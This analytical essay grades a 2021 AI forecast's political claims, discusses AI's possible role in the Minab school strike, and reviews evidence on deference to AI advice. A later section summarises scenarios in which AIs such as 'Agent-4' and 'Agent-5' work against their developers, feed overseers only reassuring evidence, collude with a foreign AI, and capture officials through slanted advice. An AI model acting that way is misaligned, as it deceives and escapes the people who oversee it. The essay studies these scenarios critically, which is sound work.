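On the first day of the war, an American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' school in the southern city of Minab. O'Connor says it killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children, though other counts differ. US databases still listed the site as part of a Revolutionary Guard naval base. According to The Decoder, citing a Los Angeles Times investigation, an intelligence analyst had flagged changes there in 2019, but the note never reached the people choosing targets, partly because their systems weren't connected. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance. The school also had a website, according to Air Force Times.

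Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence*, reports that senior commanders bypassed warnings in the databases that intelligence on possible targets was severely out of date. Two of his sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. In this respect the commanders relied on the software too little, since they should have acted on its warnings.

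People disagree about how far AI was to blame. Gizmodo reports that in March anonymous officials told the New York Times that AI was an "unlikely" cause. Albergotti's sources blamed human analysts. They said the compound would have come from a list of fixed targets compiled over decades, and that the military used AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets. They thought software comparing old and new satellite images might have prevented the strike.

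In September, however, news outlets described an unreleased Pentagon review that attributed a larger role to AI. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) lists reliance on Palantir's system as a contributing factor, along with outdated intelligence and cuts to staff who work to prevent civilian harm. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) gives a similar account and reports Palantir's reply that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

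These accounts are compatible if people made the original mistake and officers then trusted a system that repeated it. In that case, AI didn't choose the school, but it may have made an old, wrong entry look current.

Claude's part is also unclear. Early reports credited it with suggesting about 1,000 targets on the first day. But The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude doesn't directly create targets and works with Maven to identify points of interest, and heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* concluded that a chatbot apparently played no decisive part in selecting the school. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he didn't know what role Claude had played. He added that the military's use of it hadn't broken Anthropic's policies because a human makes the final decision (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school*).

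Louis Mosley, Palantir's head for the UK and Europe, had made the same argument in a BBC interview that MyJoyOnline republished. He called Maven a "support tool". When the BBC asked about commanders who might order their staff to rubber-stamp its output, he said that was a question for the military.

A human's final approval matters for legal responsibility, but it doesn't show how much the human relied on the machine. An officer who approves a target after looking only at Maven's screen is relying completely on Maven. Albergotti's sources said reviewers would normally look over targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. The number of review teams isn't public. If 20 teams shared 1,000 targets and worked non-stop for 48 hours, each target would get just under an hour. With five teams, each would get about 14 minutes, which is still longer than an internet search for the school would have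 taken.

#### What a faster system changes

Militaries made such mistakes long before they had AI. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that in his experience civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. AI that copies existing procedures could repeat such errors faster.

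The number of strikes therefore matters as well as the error rate. Suppose one strike in 1,000 hits the wrong building. A force that makes 100 strikes a day will make that mistake about once every ten days, and a force that makes 1,000 will make it about once a day. At the higher pace, AI would have to cut the error rate by 90% to keep the number of mistakes the same. Nobody has published the figures needed to tell whether Maven raised or lowered the rate.

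Steven Feldstein, a former American official, made a different criticism from O'Connor's. He thought the military was using these systems to produce as many targets as possible, and that leaders had mistaken the pace of strikes for progress towards winning. By July the American commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets was mostly exhausted, yet the war went on. People in Christiano's story also judge AI by measurable results, but they can no longer understand what it does. The mistake at Minab was easy to understand once somebody looked, and IBTimes UK reports that American personnel knew within hours that they had hit a school.

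The missing evidence may never become public. The Pentagon hadn't released its findings by 26 November. Cohen reports that by early July it hadn't ordered the detailed intelligence review that normally follows such a strike, and that Central Command let only a handful of officers see what the investigators had learned. A US official told him that the separate investigation was meant to replace the usual review. Even a full report might not show how much AI contributed. In Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a military spokesperson says there is "no way of knowing" whether specific earlier airstrikes used AI.

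### Executives and lobbyists

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told Bloomberg in 2025 that he used Copilot to summarise his messages and prepare for meetings, and that he relied on at least ten AI agents, which he compared to chiefs of staff. Microsoft sells Copilot, so he was also advertising it. In the same month, an AI-generated likeness of Klarna's chief executive presented the company's quarterly results. Some executives do use AI to brief them or present for them, but neither example suggests that the executive couldn't have explained his own business.

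A survey of 300 American executives for the software company SAP, published in 2025, found deeper reliance. Some 44% said they would override a decision they had already planned to make because of what AI told them, and 74% had more confidence in AI's advice than in that of family and friends. The second figure resembles Barnes's prediction, but it may only reflect that executives' family and friends know little about their business. The first depends on executives predicting their own behaviour, which people often misjudge. SAP also sells AI to companies like theirs. No comparable survey has asked ministers or senior civil servants whom they trust.

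AI-assisted lobbying was already possible before Christiano wrote his story. In 2019 a Harvard student, Max Weiss, used GPT-2, a much weaker predecessor of GPT-3, to submit 1,001 comments on a health policy proposal in Idaho. They made up more than half of the comments submitted, and people he tested couldn't tell them from real ones. Weiss then told the government what he had done and withdrew his comments.

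In 2025, opponents of proposed limits on gas heaters in southern California used CiviClick, a company that advertises its use of AI, to send more than 20,000 comments to the regional air quality agency. When the agency's staff contacted a few of the supposed senders, some said they hadn't written anything. The board then rejected the rules by 7 votes to 5, the Los Angeles Times reported. The regulator did what the AI-assisted lobbyists wanted, but the comments may not have changed the result, because gas companies and local politicians also opposed the rules.

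Mass campaigns didn't need language models either. New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on a 2017 federal internet rule were fake. AI mainly makes such letters more varied and therefore harder to recognise. Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent about 32,000 emails to more than 7,000 American state legislators, some written by people and some by GPT-3. The response rate for the AI's emails was less than two percentage points lower. The experiment didn't measure votes, but it shows that a legislator's office can't easily ignore only the machine-written emails.

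### Do experts defer to AI?

Psychologists often measure deference by asking someone for an estimate, giving advice, and asking again:

Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose an official puts the risk of a coup at 40%, sees an AI's estimate of 80%, and moves to 60%. The weight is 0.5 because he moved halfway to the AI's estimate. It would be 0 if he ignored the advice and 1 if he adopted it completely.

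Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore used this measure in experiments published in 2019. When 202 people guessed how heavy a man was from a photograph, they gave advice a weight of 0.45 if they thought it came from an algorithm and 0.30 if they thought it came from other people. In a similar experiment on forecasting, though, about 70 national security professionals gave algorithmic advice less weight than ordinary people did, which made their forecasts less accurate.

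In another experiment, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc gave 1,345 Dutch civil servants a prediction to use in a decision about a school employee. The civil servants were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. The researchers ran the experiment shortly after a scandal in which Dutch authorities, relying partly on a discriminatory algorithm, had wrongly accused thousands of parents of benefit fraud. That may have made the participants more cautious than usual.

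Familiarity with AI also affects how much people trust it. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn had 9,000 adults in nine countries identify aircraft with help from either an AI or a human analyst. People with almost no experience of AI tended to distrust it, while people who knew a little were the most likely to trust it too much. Participants didn't have to be experts, so the result applies to generals only if they respond to AI the way other adults do.

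These experiments mostly tested a single piece of advice, but a chatbot can explain itself and answer objections. In a more recent experiment, over 300 managers and executives forecast the price of Nvidia's shares a month ahead. They then either discussed their forecasts with one another or consulted ChatGPT. The ChatGPT group raised their forecasts on average, became more overconfident, and ended up with worse forecasts than the discussion group. Nvidia's price fluctuated a lot, however, so optimistic forecasts might have been more accurate in a different month.

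The clearest test of deference to bad advice involved doctors. In a trial in Pakistan, 44 doctors, all trained to use AI, diagnosed written cases with help from ChatGPT. For one group, the researchers put deliberate errors in the advice on half the cases. That group scored about 73%, compared with 85% for the doctors who got advice without the errors. No published experiment has tested ministers or generals this way, and none has followed an official who uses one assistant for months.

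### Whose aims the advice serves

Showing that an owner had steered a government through AI advice would require evidence that the advice favoured the owner and that officials would otherwise have chosen differently. None of the cases meets both conditions. ChatGPT's labels helped DOGE make cuts it already wanted, and the law in Porto Alegre did what Rosário asked. No case shows an AI pursuing its own goal through an official either.

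Owners of AI systems have openly tried to influence governments. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon refused, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a "supply-chain risk", as Fortune (2026) reports. Anthropic sued. The Pentagon also announced that it would phase out Claude, and Palantir said other models could replace it. A government that depended completely on its AI supplier could hardly have decided to drop it. But the dispute was about contract terms, which officials could read. They would have found it much harder to notice a slight bias in Claude's summaries.

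An AI's owner could also gain influence from officials' dependence on it even if its advice were honest. *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran* (Akram-Boshar, 2026) reports that the Trump administration supported Elon Musk's side in a federal lawsuit over one of his data centres, and cited its use of Grok in strikes on Iran. The government therefore had a military reason to protect Musk's property. It may have had political reasons too, so the case doesn't show that relying on Grok changed its position.

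If an owner secretly shifted an AI's estimates by 10 points and officials gave them a weight of 0.45, the officials' own estimates would move by 4.5 points. A shift that small could change a close decision, though rarely an easy one, and the officials would probably remember the judgement as their own. Investigators can look for such a bias only if they know what the officials asked and what the AI answered. They have Kyle's queries and the DOGE employee's prompt, but nothing comparable for Kristersson, the Emirati cabinet or the officers who approved the strike on Minab.

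## Adding up the scores and comparing them with earlier gradings

Of the 20 dated claims about politics, five came true, five came partly true and four were wrong. The evidence doesn't settle the other six. The 14 settled claims have an average outcome score of 1.07 out of 2.

| No. | Claim, shortened | Outcome | Difficulty | Outcome × difficulty | Did AI cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| | **Covert online propaganda** | | | | |
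| 1 | States use AI to make more propaganda for less money | 2 | 3 | 6 | Partly |
| 2 | AI astroturfing boosts much political content | Cannot tell | 4 | | |
| 3 | AI propaganda makes public debate worse | Cannot tell | 3 | | |
| 4 | China uses AI persuasion more energetically than the West | 1 | 2 | 2 | Partly |
| 5 | China brings forward its date for annexing Taiwan | Cannot tell | 3 | | |
| | **Persuasion in political campaigns** | | | | |
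| 6 | The first major use is to reduce vaccine hesitancy | Cannot tell | 4 | | |
| 7 | Developers train models on poll results | Cannot tell | 3 | | |
| 8 | Campaigns write and test messages with AI | 1 | 4 | 4 | Partly |
| 9 | AI propaganda grows more powerful | 2 | 3 | 6 | Yes |
| | **Chatbots and feeds** | | | | |
| 10 | Newsfeeds steer users away from offensive posts | 0 | 4 | 0 | |
| 11 | Companies reward chatbots for changing users' views | 0 | 4 | 0 | |
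| 12 | Companies retrain chatbots after public anger | 2 | 2 | 4 | Yes |
| 13 | Chatbot class consciousness | 0 | 5 | 0 | |
| 14 | Assistants argue for what the user already thinks | 2 | 3 | 6 | Yes |
| | **Divided internet, regulation and gridlock** | | | | |
| 15 | The internet splits into territories | 1 | 3 | 3 | No |
| 16 | Most people stay inside one territory | 0 | 4 | 0 | |
| 17 | People adopt their territory's opinions | Cannot tell | 3 | | |
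| 18 | Laws against AI propaganda are patchy | 2 | 2 | 4 | Partly |
| 19 | Western governments make assistants pass on official guidance | 1 | 3 | 3 | Yes |
| 20 | Western governments are in gridlock | 1 | 2 | 2 | No |
| | **Officials and executives (direction only)** | | | | |
| 21 | AI helps the Pentagon buy and deploy | Yes for deployment | | | |
| 22 | Chief executives need AI talking points | Slightly | | | |
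| 23 | Regulators adopt policies that lobbyists push with AI | Slightly | | | |

Grouping the dated claims by subject gives these averages:

| Group | Right | Partly | Wrong | Cannot tell | Hit rate, leaving out partly right claims | Mean outcome | Mean outcome × difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert propaganda | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 of 1 | 1.50 | 4.00 |
| Campaigns | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 of 1 | 1.50 | 5.00 |
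| Chatbots and feeds | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 of 5 | 0.80 | 2.00 |
| Divided internet, regulation, gridlock | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 of 2 | 1.00 | 2.40 |
| All | 5 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 5 of 9 | 1.07 | 2.86 |

The forecasts about propaganda and campaigns look the most accurate, but each group's average is based on only two settled claims. It is also harder to show that these forecasts failed, because operators and campaigns hide what they do. All five claims about chatbots and feeds could be settled, and that group has the lowest average. If the claims about astroturfing and vaccine hesitancy turned out to be wrong, which seems more likely than not, the overall mean would fall to 0.94.

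### How much the counting rules matter

| Rule | Hit rate | Mean outcome | Mean outcome × difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave partly right claims out of the hit rate | 5 of 9 (56%) | 1.07 | 2.86 |
| Count partly right claims as misses | 5 of 14 (36%) | 0.71 | 1.86 |
| Count "cannot tell" as half right | 8 of 15 (53%) | 1.05 | 3.00 |
| Give credit only if AI was at least part of the cause | 5 of 11 (45%) | 0.93 | 2.50 |
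| Give credit only if the cause check is a clear "yes" | 3 of 13 (23%) | 0.50 | 1.36 |
| Use the strictest reasonable test for each claim | 0 of 5 (0%) | 0.64 | 1.71 |

Counting "cannot tell" as half right hardly changes the mean outcome, because the mean was already close to 1. Applying the strictest tests changes it much more, since a strict scorer could lower all five fully right claims to partly right. Anyone who says the political forecasts "came true" is therefore reading them fairly generously.

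The mean score falls most when claims earn credit only for a clear "yes" on the cause check. Four claims meet that standard: AI persuasion got stronger, companies retrained chatbots after public anger, assistants learned to agree with their users, and governments pressed companies to pass on official information. All four concern what AI systems do or what people do to them, and no claim about AI changing public debate, the internet or government meets the standard.

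### Safe claims and bold ones

The difficulty ratings separate the successes from the failures almost perfectly. The nine settled claims with a difficulty of 3 or less, which were on trend or already widely expected, scored 1.56 on average, and none was wrong. The five with a difficulty of 4 or 5 scored 0.20 on average. Only the claim about campaigns earned any credit among these five, because it came partly true two years late.

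Hindsight may exaggerate this gap. Someone who knows in 2026 that a thing happened will tend to see the trend that led to it, and may score its difficulty too low. But the gap is large enough that reclassifying one or two claims wouldn't remove it. The four failed predictions were also bold by any standard, since hardly anyone else in 2021 was predicting that chatbots would complain about a rigged system.

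### Spicer's grading of the first three years

In February 2025, *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* gave Kokotajlo better marks. Jonny Spicer graded 35 statements on all subjects from the chapters for 2022 to 2024, using the scale Arb Research developed to grade science fiction writers' predictions.

| Chapter | Fully right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong | Mean outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
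| 2022 | 7 of 9 | 1 | 1 | 1.67 |
| 2023 | 5 of 10 | 4 | 1 | 1.40 |
| 2024 | 7 of 16 | 4 | 5 | 1.13 |
| All | 19 of 35 | 9 | 7 | 1.34 |

The totals here are the sums of his yearly figures. He printed totals of 8 partly right and 6 wrong statements, and an overall mean of 1.43. The corrections don't change his main finding that more than half of the statements were fully right.

Spicer spent about an hour on the grading and relied mostly on intuition, with an occasional web search. He changed several scores after showing them to the forecaster Eli Lifland, who didn't check them all. Another grader could easily have reached different results. One reader thought Kokotajlo's prediction that the hype would fade in 2024 was exactly right, though Spicer had picked it out as one of the worst misses. When Spicer had an AI model grade the earlier chapters without web access, its outcome scores differed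 from his by 0.75 on average.

His overall mark is also weak evidence about the political claims. He didn't grade the 2025 and 2026 chapters, and half of the 18 political claims taken from the story are predictions for 2026. Among the earlier claims, he overlooked the one about vaccine hesitancy. The decline from 2022 to 2024 could come from looking further ahead, as he assumed, but it could also come from the change in subject, since most of the early political claims are in the 2024 chapter. Those claims can't explain the whole decline, though, because the two 2024 statements he thought most wrong were about fading hype and new chip factories.

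### Technology and politics compared

After skimming his results, Spicer had the impression that Kokotajlo's technical claims were more accurate than his social ones. The political scores support this. Kokotajlo's 12 settled political claims average 1.00, compared with 1.34 for the claims Spicer graded, which covered a mixture of subjects. Only a third of the political claims were fully right, compared with 54% of those Spicer graded. The comparison is rough because the political claims were graded against written tests, while Spicer could judge each statement as he went.

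Spicer cites an average outcome of 0.82 for Isaac Asimov and an average of 2.50 after multiplying by difficulty. Kokotajlo's political claims average 2.58 after the same multiplication. Nearly matching Asimov isn't a strong result for Kokotajlo, because Asimov was looking 36 years ahead on average and Kokotajlo at most about five.

The biggest difference is in the bold claims. On technology, some of Kokotajlo's most specific forecasts were right. He predicted that the largest training run by 2024 would use about 5 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and in June of that year a reader pointed out that this exactly matched the central estimate of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power. He also foresaw that companies would improve models by having them write notes to themselves before answering, and then combine the models into agents that carry out tasks. He told Collier that he had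 worked out the obvious next step at each stage and been lucky with the exact years.

This is partly because he could forecast the size of models by extending trends that the researcher Ajeya Cotra and others had already measured. No comparable data existed for the share of political posts that bots boost, or for how many voters a persuasive text converts. A political forecast also has to predict how people will choose to use the technology. A company that can make a model more capable will nearly always do so, but whether it then trains the model to change people's politics depends on its owners, its staff, the law and the risk of getting caught.

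Spicer thought the story underestimated what AI would be able to do. In the story, hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots in 2026, but according to Kokotajlo the real number was already in the billions. AI also beat human players at Diplomacy about three years earlier than in the story. The four wrong political claims, however, all overestimated how much AI would change politics. Someone who corrected for both errors would expect stronger AI than in the story, but less political change from AI of a given strength.

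Not all of his technical forecasts were right. Chip factories took longer to build than he expected. He also thought companies would train assistants on video games, but that turned out to cost too much for the revenue it might bring in. The factory forecast at least resembles his political misses, since building a factory also depends on much more than what AI can do.

### "He got it all right"

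Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, gave the most enthusiastic verdict. In April 2025 he wrote that Kokotajlo "got it all right", then listed three exceptions. American limits on chip exports to China and AI's success at the game Diplomacy both came earlier than forecast, and the rise in AI propaganda "failed to materialize".

Alexander had a reason to be generous, because he had helped write and publicise *AI 2027*, the new scenario by Kokotajlo and several colleagues, and was introducing it to his readers. But his verdict is reasonable for the 2021 story as a whole, which he thought could pass for a somewhat garbled history of the previous four years. Most of that history was technical, so a reader could agree with him and still put little trust in the political parts.

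He graded the propaganda forecast too harshly in one respect, since states had adopted AI for propaganda by 2024 much as Kokotajlo forecast, but no evidence had appeared that this changed public debate.

### Kokotajlo's changing verdicts

Kokotajlo began to revise his view of the political forecasts soon after ChatGPT came out. He commented under *What 2026 looks like* that he had become a bit less concerned about AI propaganda, though he wasn't sure why, and that it was too early to tell whether events were diverging from the story. A month earlier he had felt "mildly bad" about giving chatbots such a large part in the story, but the reception of ChatGPT persuaded him that he had been basically right about them.

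In October 2023 he reversed his forecast of chatbot class consciousness. He thought he had been right that users would dislike "censored" chatbots, but had overlooked how few companies could build the best models. Those companies could all train their chatbots to avoid talking about sentience, ethics or AI rights, and anyone who objected would have to settle for a weaker model. He added that he could probably have worked this out in 2021 with more thought.

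The revised forecast was right that chatbots with grievances wouldn't become normal, but wrong that the companies would agree on silence. By 2026 Anthropic was publishing long documents about Claude's character, while OpenAI presented ChatGPT more as a tool. The original forecast had relied too heavily on competition between companies, and the revision overcorrected by expecting them to act together.

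By February 2025 he had also conceded that the separate Mormon internet never appeared. In 2026 he told Collier that he had "basically missed" on propaganda. It had happened, he said, but less than he had feared. In an exchange on the website Second Thoughts, he stressed that this admission applied only to the 2021 story, because *AI 2027* depicted hardly any AI propaganda by mid-2026.

He didn't concede everything to Collier. He had "huge error bars" on the effect of bots, and thought it could be negligible or as large as he had forecast without anyone noticing. The people who run the bots know more, but they don't publish papers. He also gave an example of how bots could matter without winning arguments. When he wants to know what ordinary people think of something, such as Anthropic's published principles for Claude, he reads the comments on Reddit and Twitter and assumes they are typical,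 even though he knows this is a bad method.

Astroturfing could plausibly work that way, and researchers would learn little about it from view counts for individual propaganda posts. That possibility supports the grade of "cannot tell" on whether AI propaganda damaged public debate. It supports his claim about volume less well, because platforms would probably notice if bots boosted a large share of all political posts.

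### Testing his explanations

Kokotajlo usually explains the miss by saying that governments, companies and parties were slower to use AI for propaganda than he had feared. He told Collier that he was no longer sure this was true, and the scores support his doubt. States weren't slow, but campaigns were about two years late, so the explanation fits them. As far as anyone knows, technology companies have never rewarded a chatbot for changing users' opinions, and calling them slow assumes that they eventually will.

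His other main explanation is that technology companies stopped leaning openly to the left, which gave conservatives less reason to leave and build their own networks. This explains well why the two Western territories did not form, and it explains much of what happened to moderation.

A change in the companies' political sympathies can't be the full explanation, because right-leaning owners could have used the same methods for their own side. Musk did push Grok's answers to the right, but there is no evidence that xAI measured whether users' opinions followed and trained on the result. A more basic obstacle, which Kokotajlo mentioned himself, is that opinions are hard to measure. Experimenters use before-and-after surveys, which would be awkward to run secretly on the users of a commercial chatbot.

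Collier suggested that people are hard to persuade on their core political beliefs. The experiments partly support this, since chatbots changed people's views on presidential candidates much less than on less familiar issues. But the chatbots still had some effect on views of candidates, and newer models were more persuasive than older ones. Propagandists had a bigger problem getting anyone to read their content or talk to their chatbots, which neither Collier nor Kokotajlo gave much weight in the interview.

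A reader of the interview argued that Kokotajlo had been right because AI now influences people in less visible ways, through flattering chatbots, automatic removal of posts and feeds that determine what they see. Some of this is happening, and Barnes predicted the flattery. But the 2021 story described AI steering people towards chosen opinions, which is different from flattering them. Counting flattery as a success would make the forecast almost impossible to get wrong.

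### What other people expected

Kokotajlo's mistakes weren't unusual for the time. He later recalled that people he knew at OpenAI and Anthropic had thought the story was about right when it appeared. The reader who drew predictions from his earlier essay, *Persuasion Tools*, in December 2021 also expected the internet to split into Chinese, "US Blue" and "US Red" parts. Collier remembered that even people who were fairly sceptical about AI had worried about misinformation.

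One commenter in 2021 thought that dividing the internet would take longer than the story allowed. Kokotajlo replied that five years might be enough only for a start, and that it was probably too bold to expect a complete set of right-wing services by 2024 or so. He wrote that most of the Western right would probably still be on Facebook. His reply was a better forecast than the 2026 chapter, which he left unchanged.

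Kokotajlo's essay from November 2020 was also milder. Its forecast of a modest decline in public reasoning fits the evidence better than the story does, though the experiments suggest that persuasion tools improved faster than he expected. He was sometimes too cautious. In December 2021 he doubted that chatbots would ever become a big deal, but ChatGPT became one within about a year.

Barnes, who was more sceptical than most, warned that fears about persuasion were especially likely to be exaggerated because social media was already a subject of political conflict. She also said that people who had worried about a decline in public reasoning had usually been wrong. The two claims from her central world score 2 and 1. Two claims are far too few to show that she was the better forecaster, and hers were also less dramatic than most of Kokotajlo's. CSET avoided the error in another way, by declining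 to predict whether governments would use what its experiments had shown to be possible.

Alexander's post on Astral Codex Ten in early 2023, after ChatGPT's release, gave the best early account of why propaganda might have less effect than expected. He pointed out that a single prolific writer already produced more arguments against Covid vaccines than most people would ever read. A million imitations would make little difference, because what people see depends on media coverage and their own habits. He thought bots that posed as friends were a more serious danger, but expected users to screen out strangers, platforms to demand proof of identity, and companies to fear the anger of customers who found out. He gave a 95% chance that in 2030 fewer than 10% of his readers would report having had a good friend for more than a month who turned out, or seemed likely, to be a chatbot.

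His point about attention proved right for most of the exposed operations, whose posts hardly anyone saw. His suggestion that governments and large companies would gain the most from propaganda bots was less accurate. It fits China, but there is little sign of it in the West.

Most of these writers were too quick to assume that cheaply produced text would be influential. CSET had shown that a model could write propaganda, and later experiments showed that reading it could change people's minds, but neither result shows that many people will come across it. Writers also tended to imagine technology companies promoting a political cause, when most companies had more to gain from keeping their users. And because they were thinking mainly about how AI would reach the public, they paid little attention to politicians asking chatbots what to do.

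## How far the record supports later scenarios of AI advisors capturing leaders

AI scenarios written from 2025 on focus much more on officials who ask an AI what to do. In several, an AI or its owner takes over a government mainly by advising the people who run it. Kokotajlo co-wrote the best known of these, and its introduction cites his 2021 forecast as a success. That forecast is a good reason to take his views on technology seriously, but it is little evidence about captured leaders. Hardly any of its claims concerned them, and most of the closely related claims failed or came true for reasons other than AI.

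### How leaders come to depend on AI in the later stories

*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025), follows an invented American company called OpenBrain, whose AI systems, Agent-1 to Agent-5, help build their own successors. People inside the company are the first to depend on these systems. In the scenario, Agent-3 starts giving advice in June 2027 on dividing up resources and handling the government. Staff are wary of deferring to it, but become less wary as its short-term advice keeps turning out well. It is less useful for decisions whose effects are hard to judge, because it tends to flatter.

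By October, researchers have evidence that Agent-4 is working against the company. A committee of company and government representatives votes 6 to 4 to keep using it. Agent-4 then designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's interests, and Agent-5 makes sure that the committee sees only reassuring evidence. In December, cabinet-level officials, military leaders and the most powerful members of Congress get direct access to Agent-5. Most of them talk to it for hours a day, and within a few months losing it would feel like losing a laptop and a best friend at once. Agent-5 slants its advice slightly and arranges exchanges of favours between politicians. By mid-2028 the authorities almost always do what it recommends.

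"AI 2027" depicts Agent-5 doing ordinary lobbying and deliberately avoids claiming that an AI could talk anyone into anything. According to the scenario, the plot would work even if Agent-5 were no better at politics than a typical corporate lobbyist. Officials trust Agent-5 because its advice is excellent, and because they already want to believe it is safe while they race China.

AI 2027 has a second ending, in which the company builds an AI that is loyal to the oversight committee. The AI gives the committee "extremely good advice" on pursuing the committee's own goals. Nobody captures these leaders, but the outcome for everyone else depends on whether those goals are good.

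*How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (2025), by Alex Kastner, describes AI advisors that serve one man. It was published by the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo founded after he left OpenAI. In the scenario, the chief executive of OpenBrain, a fictional AI company, secretly makes its AIs loyal to him. When members of the oversight committee consider seizing more power, Agent-4 dissuades them by exaggerating the risks. By late 2028, everyone ambitious has handed over some decisions to Agent-5, which gives the chief executive better advice than it gives others and sabotages his rivals at crucial moments. It also influences most social media feeds and promotes flattering stories about him. An ally wins the presidency, and the chief executive ends up ruling from behind the scenes.

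In January 2025, Jan Kulveit and colleagues put forward the idea of "gradual disempowerment", in which people lose power to AI without anyone plotting it. They argued that economies and states have served people only because they needed people to function, and that this protection disappears once AI does the work better. *Gradual disempowerment*, published by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, explains how leaders might come to rely on AI. In its scenario, politicians use AI advisers to win elections, and their rivals copy them. Later, a company's board tries to overrule its AI, and the share price collapses because the AI had the better strategy. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has described something similar, saying that the models might "kind of accidentally take over the world" (Washington Times, 2025).

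The AI Futures Project published two more scenarios in 2026. In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), three American companies are nearly tied in AI development, and manipulation by AI matters more than in *AI 2027*. After a rival company's AI helps test Agent-4, officials conclude that Agent-4 is probably working against people, and the president orders a shutdown. But China's leading AI, which has secretly allied with Agent-4, steers Chinese experts into doubting the test, which is easy because the country's leaders already believe America wants to dominate the world. Agent-4 then contacts leaders in dozens of other countries and tells them that they only need to trust it more than they trust the United States. The United States can give up Agent-4 because it has another AI almost as good, but most of the other governments have no such alternative.

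The second is a wish list rather than a forecast. In *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander describes a future in which trustworthy AI advisers help voters and politicians choose better policies, and people eventually hand control of nuclear weapons to AI. The leaders in Plan A rely on AI at least as much as leaders in the takeover stories do, but they first spend years making sure it is on their side. Heavy reliance on AI therefore isn't enough to show that anyone has captured a government.

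### The 2021 story as a credential

*AI 2027* introduces the 2021 story as a "lower-effort" scenario that got many things wrong but was "surprisingly successful" overall. It names four successes: models that reason in writing before they answer, better results from letting models run for longer, American controls on chip exports, and training runs costing $100 million. None of these is about AI influencing voters or officials, although the story in *AI 2027* depends on such influence.

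In July 2026 Alexander again cited Kokotajlo's "eerie accuracy" when introducing Plan A. He also credited *AI 2027* with foreseeing how fast coding agents would take over in early 2026. That counts in its favour, but it is another success in forecasting technology. Its timing has been less accurate. According to the Observer, its authors estimated in February 2026 that AI was advancing at about two-thirds of the pace in their story, and they now expected human-level AI between 2029 and 2032.

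### Six links from advice to control

Most of the capture stories need six things to happen. The 2021 forecasts tested some of them much better than others.

| Link | Nearest forecasts from 2021 | How they fared |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI is good enough to be worth consulting | Kokotajlo's technical claims | Mostly right |
| 2. Leaders consult it on weighty choices | None with a date | Untested, though a few leaders now say they do |
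| 3. They defer to it when they can't check the advice | Barnes's pessimistic world, about ordinary users | Not due until 2031 |
| 4. The AI or its owner has different aims from theirs | Companies reward chatbots for changing users' views; chatbots develop grievances | Both wrong, but neither was about advising leaders |
| 5. The advice shifts decisions and nobody notices | AI persuasion gets stronger; assistants agree with their users | Both right, but the evidence is about opinions and answers, not decisions |
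| 6. The shifts add up to control | AI propaganda damages public debate, splits the internet and paralyses governments | The first is unsettled; the others came partly true, but not because of AI |

Only the first link has had a proper test. The test of the fourth was weak, because a company could train its public chatbot honestly and still slant the version it sells to a ministry. Changes to Grok's political answers suggest that an owner can slant a model, but not that anyone has done so to steer a government.

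The two successful forecasts on the fifth link have opposite implications for the risk of capture. If AI is getting more persuasive, a slanted adviser becomes more dangerous. But an adviser that repeats what the minister already thinks doesn't change the minister's views.

Gradual disempowerment doesn't require every step in this chain. It can happen without anyone hiding anything, and leaders may see exactly what is happening but be unable to stop because their rivals won't stop. The lack of evidence for secret steering therefore matters less for that account than for *AI 2027* or Kastner's story.

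### What the hit rate is worth

A simple calculation shows how much the 2021 record should change anyone's mind. Before seeing any results, treat every possible hit rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. If a forecaster then gets *k* claims right out of *n*, the chance that the next claim of the same kind is right is:

(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

With no claims, this gives 1/2. One success out of one gives 2/3, and it takes many claims to get close to 0 or 1.

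The formula assumes the claims are independent. The last column of the table below adjusts for correlation between them, again assumed to average 0.3, by reducing *n* and *k* by the same proportion.

| Claims | Fully right | Estimate for the next claim | After allowing for correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political, leaving out partly right claims | 5 of 9 | 55% | 53% |
| Political, counting partly right claims as misses | 5 of 14 | 38% | 42% |
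| Political, difficulty 4 or 5 only | 0 of 5 | 14% | 23% |
| Spicer's mixed subjects, counting partly right claims as misses | 19 of 35 | 54% | 53% |

The correction pulls every estimate towards 50%, because there is less evidence than there seemed to be. It also narrows the gap between Spicer's mixed list and the political claims, from about 17 points to 11. It is plausible that forecasts were better on technology than on politics, but a few correlated claims can't establish that. The true rate could easily be 20 points higher or lower than the 42% estimate.

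The row for difficult claims is the most relevant to scenarios of captured leaders. In 2025 no trend pointed to an AI running the American government within three years, so a grader would have rated that claim 4 or 5 for difficulty. The starting estimate affects the result more than the record does. Someone who started at 50% would move to 23% after seeing Kokotajlo's difficult claims, but 50% is generous because most bold political predictions fail. Someone who expected only one in ten such predictions to come true, and held that view about as firmly as if it rested on ten cases, would move from 10% to about 8%.

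### Why a plausible story can be unlikely

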